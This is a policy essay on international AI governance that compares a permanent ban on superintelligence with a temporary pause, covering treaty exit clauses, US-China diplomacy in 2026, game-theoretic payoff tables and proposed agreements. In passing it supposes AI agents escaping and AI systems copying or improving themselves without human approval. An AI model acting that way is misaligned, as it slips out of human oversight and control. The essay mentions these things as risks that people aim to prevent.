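If a permanent ban allowed withdrawal on three months' notice, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does, the slower rival would fall behind by more than the present gap between the United States and China. A pause that left the training clusters in place would need less notice, because both sides could restart almost at once. Destroying the means to break a permanent ban therefore makes the ban more convincing, but it also makes a sudden withdrawal more dangerous.

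A drawback of longer notice is that if a country outside the treaty built a data centre in four months, members with a 12-month notice period would be bound for another eight months while that country trained its AI. Finke proposes four months' notice for that situation. That is fairly short: of 86 international agreements whose notice periods Koremenos and a colleague studied, about 28% had periods of four months or less. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

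A treaty could avoid this conflict by requiring long notice from any member that withdraws on its own, while letting all the members agree to suspend it immediately. The Vienna Convention already allows parties to end a treaty at any time by unanimous consent. A member secretly working with the outsider could refuse to suspend the treaty, but the others might then have grounds to act against it for breaking the treaty.

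Negotiators could also set a waiting period during which no member may give notice. Helfer reports Koremenos's finding that treaties tend to have longer notice periods when members have strong reasons to cheat, and longer waiting periods when governments want to bind their successors. Both conditions would apply to a permanent ban on superintelligence. The Paris climate agreement required a three-year wait and then a year's notice, so the United States remained a member until November 2020, although President Trump had announced in June 2017 that it would leave. He could still abandon US climate policies in the meantime.

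An exit clause would need careful drafting, because North Korea found a gap in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It gave notice in March 1993 and suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced it was leaving and claimed it needed to wait only one more day. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. An AI treaty could close this gap by requiring a state that cancelled its notice to serve the full notice period if it later decided to leave.

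### A term that can become indefinite

For campaigners who want a permanent ban but can't yet win one, the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better model than New START. Both began with a fixed term, but only the Non-Proliferation Treaty had a clause that let its members make the restriction indefinite. Governments can accept such a clause easily when they sign because it leaves the hard decision for later. Supporters also don't have to negotiate and ratify a new treaty before the first one expires.

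The initial term would have to be much shorter than 25 years, because governments could not predict what AI would look like that far ahead. Finke recommends five years. But a short term gives members less time to get used to the restriction. Germany and Italy had 25 years to build their security policies around not having the bomb. After five years, companies and generals might still be waiting for the treaty to end.

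The 1995 vote was also easier than a vote on superintelligence would be. Most members were renouncing weapons they didn't have and no longer wanted, and the five nuclear powers could keep theirs. Under a permanent ban on superintelligence, the countries closest to building it would have to give up the most. They might accept the ban if five years of safety research had made the danger look worse, but encouraging results would give them a reason to let the treaty end.

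Majority voting would help little in a treaty between two countries, because either could block an indefinite extension. The treaty could still extend the restriction for another fixed period if they disagreed, much as Article X ruled out an immediate end to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Either country could then leave only by giving notice and explaining why.

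## Would the United States and China accept either?

The United States and China probably wouldn't accept either at present. President Trump has promised to encourage AI rather than restrain it. President Xi wants AI to stay under human control, which is compatible with a halt but doesn't require one. If both came to fear superintelligence, they would probably find a short pause easiest to accept. A permanent ban that covered only superintelligence might still suit the leading country better than a pause of several years, because its rival could catch up during a long pause and the race would resume when the pause ended.

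### What the two presidents want

At the United Nations on 22 September 2026, Trump called international oversight of AI a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). He also said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and promised to encourage the technology (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). According to the Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026), he claimed to be leading China "by a lot" and again called warnings about AI safety a hoax. Stan could not find an official transcript, and news organisations' versions of the speech differ in places, but the main points are clear.

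A president who believes this has no reason to accept even a six-month pause, since a halt would slow growth without preventing anything. But Trump seems to object more to foreign control than to control itself. He told the UN that American law enforcement would rein in the industry if necessary, and earlier in the year his administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A deal he personally negotiated with Xi might therefore have a better chance than a UN treaty on the same terms.

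In the same speech, Trump announced that US government documents would call AI "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. The new official term covers even an ordinary chatbot, so a ban on "super intelligence" would sound like a ban on the whole AI industry.

Xi told Trump in Washington that week that their countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account described in Stan's (2026) *‘Always under human control’*. The title phrase is China's main official formula on the subject. It sets a condition for AI but does not forbid any particular kind, despite the word "always". It would allow superintelligence if researchers learned to control it, but would imply a permanent ban if control is impossible, as Stop AI believes.

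China's wording is therefore closest to a conditional ban, and its diplomats could sign one without contradicting themselves. They could just as easily reply that Chinese AI is already under human control and that nothing needs to stop. Before the UN meeting, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI. Roytburg reports that neither China nor the United States supported the call.

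Chinese commentators have been suspicious of American motives. State media and other commentators cited by Asia Times (2026) thought Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing its lead, and that more American restrictions would only make Chinese companies self-sufficient. They would probably see an American proposal for a pause as another attempt to hold China back. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, published a complaint that China had not set out a clear public agenda for the dialogue, which left the United States to shape much of it.

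Some senior Chinese scientists favour limits. After a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Andrew Yao and Western colleagues stated that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. That limit has no end date, but it is much narrower than a ban on superintelligence, and Yao does not speak for the Chinese government.

### What they have agreed

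After the September summit, both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits (fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). It is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

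Neither arrangement limits AI development, so the choice between a permanent ban and a temporary pause doesn't arise. They could still help with a later agreement. Parties to a pause would need a way to raise suspected breaches, and a government used to telling its rival about escaped AI agents might find inspections a little easier to accept.

The presidents next met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of the meeting differ in emphasis. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but did not define it. He may have meant AI in general, given his new vocabulary. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) emphasised their disagreement, with Trump warning that regulation could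 hamper innovation and Xi calling for human control.

The most specific claim came a day later from the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. He told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But neither side has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

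| Date | Commitment | Form | Limit on AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Joint statement by Presidents Biden and Xi | None |
| September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | Government announcements | None |
| November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails" | News reports of the Shenzhen talks | Not specified |
| November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's account on television | None |

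None of these is a treaty. Even the sentence about nuclear weapons was harder to agree on than it looks, because Chinese officials tend to distrust American proposals for reducing risk, according to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). A promise to give up superintelligence would be a much larger step.

BigGo Finance reported that the United States also tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting. These restrictions slow China but not the United States. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the United States intends to stay ahead, and that a pause would serve the same purpose.

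### Freezing the gap or closing it

A halt could be a freeze, which stops both countries on the same day, or a ceiling, which bars both from developing AI beyond a certain level. Suppose American developers are seven months ahead, as Finke estimates. Under a freeze, China would stay seven months behind until the freeze ended. Under a ceiling, China could keep going until it reached the permitted level, and the American lead would then disappear even if both countries complied.

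The United States should therefore prefer a freeze and China a ceiling, and the choice matters more the longer the halt lasts. China could tolerate being behind for another six months, but a permanent freeze would keep it behind for good, which is roughly what Germany and Italy feared from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States could accept a six-month ceiling set just above its best models, but it would eventually lose its lead under a permanent one.

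A ban on superintelligence alone would set a high limit. Companies in both countries could keep improving AI below it, so China would have a chance to catch up, and the two governments would go on competing over chips, weapons and markets. Each government would give up the chance to use superintelligence to win a decisive victory, in return for no longer having to fear that the other would do so.

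This makes a narrow ban more attractive to both countries than one might expect of a permanent measure. Its main problem is that the competition it allows would bring both of them closer to the limit it sets. A country whose AI could already do nearly all AI research might be a few months from superintelligence, so if that country broke the ban, its rival would have very little time to react.

Neither country has much reason to stop alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused by itself, the most advanced Chinese company would catch up in about six months. In Gan's illustrative model, catching up takes a year.

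Gan also finds that a unilateral slowdown can make the world less safe. One of the rules in the model delays the use of new AI systems in AI research, much like the waiting period Amodei proposes. The rule lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the overall chance of one, because the delay comes late in development, when catching up gives the follower very capable AI. The result probably depends partly on an assumption that the follower's safety research is half as productive as the leader's. An American official would find the result a convenient argument against restraint, but it also supports getting China to sign.

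### How much does the size of the lead matter?

Suppose that winning the race and surviving is worth 1 to a government, while losing the race or causing a catastrophe is worth 0. A world in which nobody ever builds superintelligence is worth w, which is somewhere in between. If the government has a chance q of winning, and the winner has a chance r of causing a catastrophe, then racing is worth q(1 − r). The government should prefer a permanent ban if

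w > q(1 − r).

The table uses a 10% risk of catastrophe. Each government estimates its own chance of winning, so the two estimates need not add up to 100%.

| Situation | US estimate of its chance | Chinese estimate of its chance | Least a ban must be worth to the US | Least a ban must be worth to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large American lead | 90% | 10% | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Small American lead | 60% | 40% | 0.54 | 0.36 |
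| Unknown lead, both unsure | 50% | 50% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Unknown lead, both confident | 80% | 60% | 0.72 | 0.54 |

If the American lead is large, China is likely to want a ban and the United States is likely to be reluctant. A small lead makes agreement easier, because the United States then has a substantial chance of losing the race. Agreement on a ban is most likely when neither government has any idea who would win.

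The current lead looks small. Finke puts it at seven months, and Scher and colleagues put it at six. But the last row of the table may better describe what the two governments believe. Trump says America is far ahead, while Chinese state media say Washington is afraid of falling behind. Both might believe what they say, because companies keep their stronger models to themselves and outsiders mostly compare the released ones. If each government expects to win, a ban is harder for both to accept.

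Beliefs about danger can matter even more than beliefs about the lead. If the risk of catastrophe were 50% instead of 10%, a ban would only have to be worth 0.45 to a United States that was 90% sure of winning. (The model is generous to a ban in one respect, because it treats losing the race as no better than extinction. A government that could live with coming second would want more from a ban.)

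A pause only postpones the race, so its value depends on the odds when the race restarts. Take the case of the large American lead, and suppose that a five-year pause under a ceiling would let China draw level while safety research cut the risk of catastrophe to 5%. Ignoring the value of the five years themselves, the options would be worth this much:

| Option | Worth to the US | Worth to China |
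|---|---|---|
| Race now | 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81 | 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.09 |
| Six-month pause that costs the US two points of its 90% chance | 0.88 × 0.90 ≈ 0.79 | 0.12 × 0.90 ≈ 0.11 |
| Five-year pause under a ceiling | 0.5 × 0.95 ≈ 0.48 | 0.5 × 0.95 ≈ 0.48 |
| Five-year freeze that preserves the lead | 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86 | 0.1 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10 |
| Permanent ban | w | w |

The United States would prefer a permanent ban to the five-year ceiling if a world without superintelligence is worth more than 0.48. It would most prefer the five-year freeze unless a ban is worth more than 0.86, but the freeze would give China almost nothing. The two governments could therefore agree that AI is dangerous and still reject each other's preferred pause. A permanent ban might then be the compromise, because it does not depend on who would be ahead when the race restarted.

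These differences shrink when the American lead is small. The United States would give up less of an advantage by accepting a five-year ceiling, and a freeze would be less insulting to China. That is another reason to negotiate while the gap is a few months, though it also gives an American government that expects to pull further ahead a reason to wait.

### An agreement with no end date

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, drafted an agreement to show how governments could carry out the prohibition in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement. The agreement is a conditional ban because it would stop progress towards superintelligence only until developers could continue safely, which might take decades.

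The United States and China would be the first members of a council governing the agreement. Keeping the council small would make it easier to change the rules quickly, and a founding seat might reassure China that the agreement was not American-led. The agreement would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

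The limit of 10^24 is a tenth of the threshold for the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the computation this limit allows. People could keep using existing AI, but companies could not lawfully train another model on the scale of those they were already selling.

Under the agreement, nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect universities and fairly small companies. Police and intelligence agencies would search for undeclared chips, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the declared ones. The agreement would also ban some research on AI algorithms, and interviews and whistleblowers would help detect violations.

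Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would mean giving up the American lead, hurting industry and financial markets, and possibly exposing sensitive information to inspectors. China could complain that the agreement favoured the United States, because Americans could keep using their best existing models while the training limit would prevent Chinese companies from building new ones to match.

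Scher and colleagues wrote their proposed agreement for the AI of late 2025, and warned that advances in AI or in how companies develop it could make the agreement less effective. AI has advanced a great deal since then. They also describe how governments could build up to the full agreement in stages.

### A pause with dates

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would require less at first. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040. During the pause, each government declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, companies train models only in audited clusters, and research is open to scrutiny.

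| | Scher and colleagues' agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| When development stops | When the agreement takes effect | 2035 |
| When it resumes | Once it is safe, perhaps after decades | 2040 |
| How capable AI may become first | No further than existing models | About as capable as top human experts |
| Main American sacrifice | The lead, and new frontier models | Five years, and perhaps the lead |
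| Main Chinese sacrifice | A chance to match the best American models | Secrecy, and five years |

Plan A should be easier to sign because neither country gives up superintelligence and neither has to stop until years later. The gap between 2029 and 2035 would also give inspectors time to practise before anyone's security depended on them. If the pause caps AI at the level of top experts, China could reach that level a little after the United States and wait there. The United States would then restart without its lead, which a president might struggle to explain to voters.

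The delay is also Plan A's biggest weakness. A president would have to honour a 2029 promise in 2035, after at least one presidential election, just as AI became as good as the best human experts and the temptation to keep developing it was strongest. A country that cheated during the pause would also start closer to superintelligence than one that broke Scher and colleagues' agreement.

The AI Futures Project thinks the trouble is worthwhile partly because of its own risk estimates. In a worked example that Gan uses, requiring outside assessors to estimate each company's risk, and letting the government cap it, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. These figures are judgements, but a government that believed a 40% risk would remain under regulation would want more than regulation.

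### Could the political will appear?

Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for the agreement they propose. Carlsmith thinks this could change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world, and that governments have made efforts on a similar scale when they cared enough. He adds that frontier AI needs large numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments something to control.

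He also argues that people may exaggerate the difficulty by assuming that the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both slow down. If the rival races, you do better by racing too, because coming first is safer and gives you a better future if humanity survives. But if the rival holds back, racing raises the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points, and you may do better by holding back too.

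Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and its outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. If Americans assume that China will cheat, they will race, and China will have good reason to race too. Remarks like Trump's, that whoever wins superintelligence wins, make racing more likely.

Carlsmith's numbers can also show why the length of a slowdown matters. Let an American-led future be worth 1 to the United States and a shared one be worth s. Racing alone is worth 0.5, and slowing down together, with a 10% risk, is worth 0.9s, so the United States should hold back if s is more than about 0.56. But that 10% depends on the countries slowing down for long enough to make superintelligence much safer. If a six-month pause cut the risk only to 45%, holding back would be worth 0.55s, and s would have to be more than about 0.91.

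By this reasoning, a government that fears superintelligence has less reason to want a short pause than a long one, even though a short one is easier to keep. Under a permanent ban that held, nobody would face the risk, and the United States should hold back if a world without superintelligence is worth more than half as much as an American-led world with it. Many people would readily agree that it is, though perhaps not those who share Bostrom's hopes for curing disease and ageing.

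None of this would persuade a government that sees little or no danger. If the risk were 1% whatever anyone did, the United States would get 0.99 from racing alone and 0.99s from slowing down together, so it would race unless it valued a shared future (s) as highly as its own victory (1). Carlsmith acknowledges that such a government might race regardless and would not want an agreement even if everyone else kept it. Campaigners for either a pause or a ban therefore have to convince the White House that the danger is serious before the choice between the two policies matters much.

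Trump has been more flexible in practice than in his speeches. He hosted Xi two days after denouncing the globalist scheme, and the White House announced the incident channel that same week. The channel was a small concession and therefore weak evidence, but it suggests that he can make a limited deal with China without admitting that he was wrong about the danger. He might be able to present a short pause after a serious accident as that kind of deal, but a permanent ban would be much harder to present that way.

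Carlsmith worries that international restraint could concentrate power or unwisely give up ground to authoritarian governments. Both worries are greater for a permanent ban. An international body that could inspect every large data centre for a year would inconvenience companies, but a permanent one would also need safeguards against misuse by whoever ends up running it.

### Countries that refuse to sign

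Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A one-year pause could therefore leave out most other countries, but a permanent ban would have to cover every country that might ever obtain enough chips. Scher and colleagues propose offering reluctant governments security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and imposing sanctions and chip export limits on those that still refuse.

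Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares expect few countries to refuse a ban. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that no leader who understood the danger would want to build superintelligence. They point out that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons. But North Korea did build them, against the wishes of every great power, and Yudkowsky and Soares think building superintelligence would be enough to kill everyone.

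They accept that some leaders might not be convinced, and would allow military force against a country that kept working towards superintelligence. They cite as precedent the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The same threat would be far less credible against nuclear-armed Russia, and it could not enforce a ban on the United States or China, the countries most likely to break one.

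A threat of force also lasts only as long as governments are willing to carry it out. During a one-year pause, most of the leaders who made the threat would still be in office. Under a permanent ban, their successors would have to be ready to go to war over a danger that nobody would have seen if the ban had worked. Yudkowsky and Soares say that 80 years without superintelligence might well be enough, but most alliances have not lasted that long.
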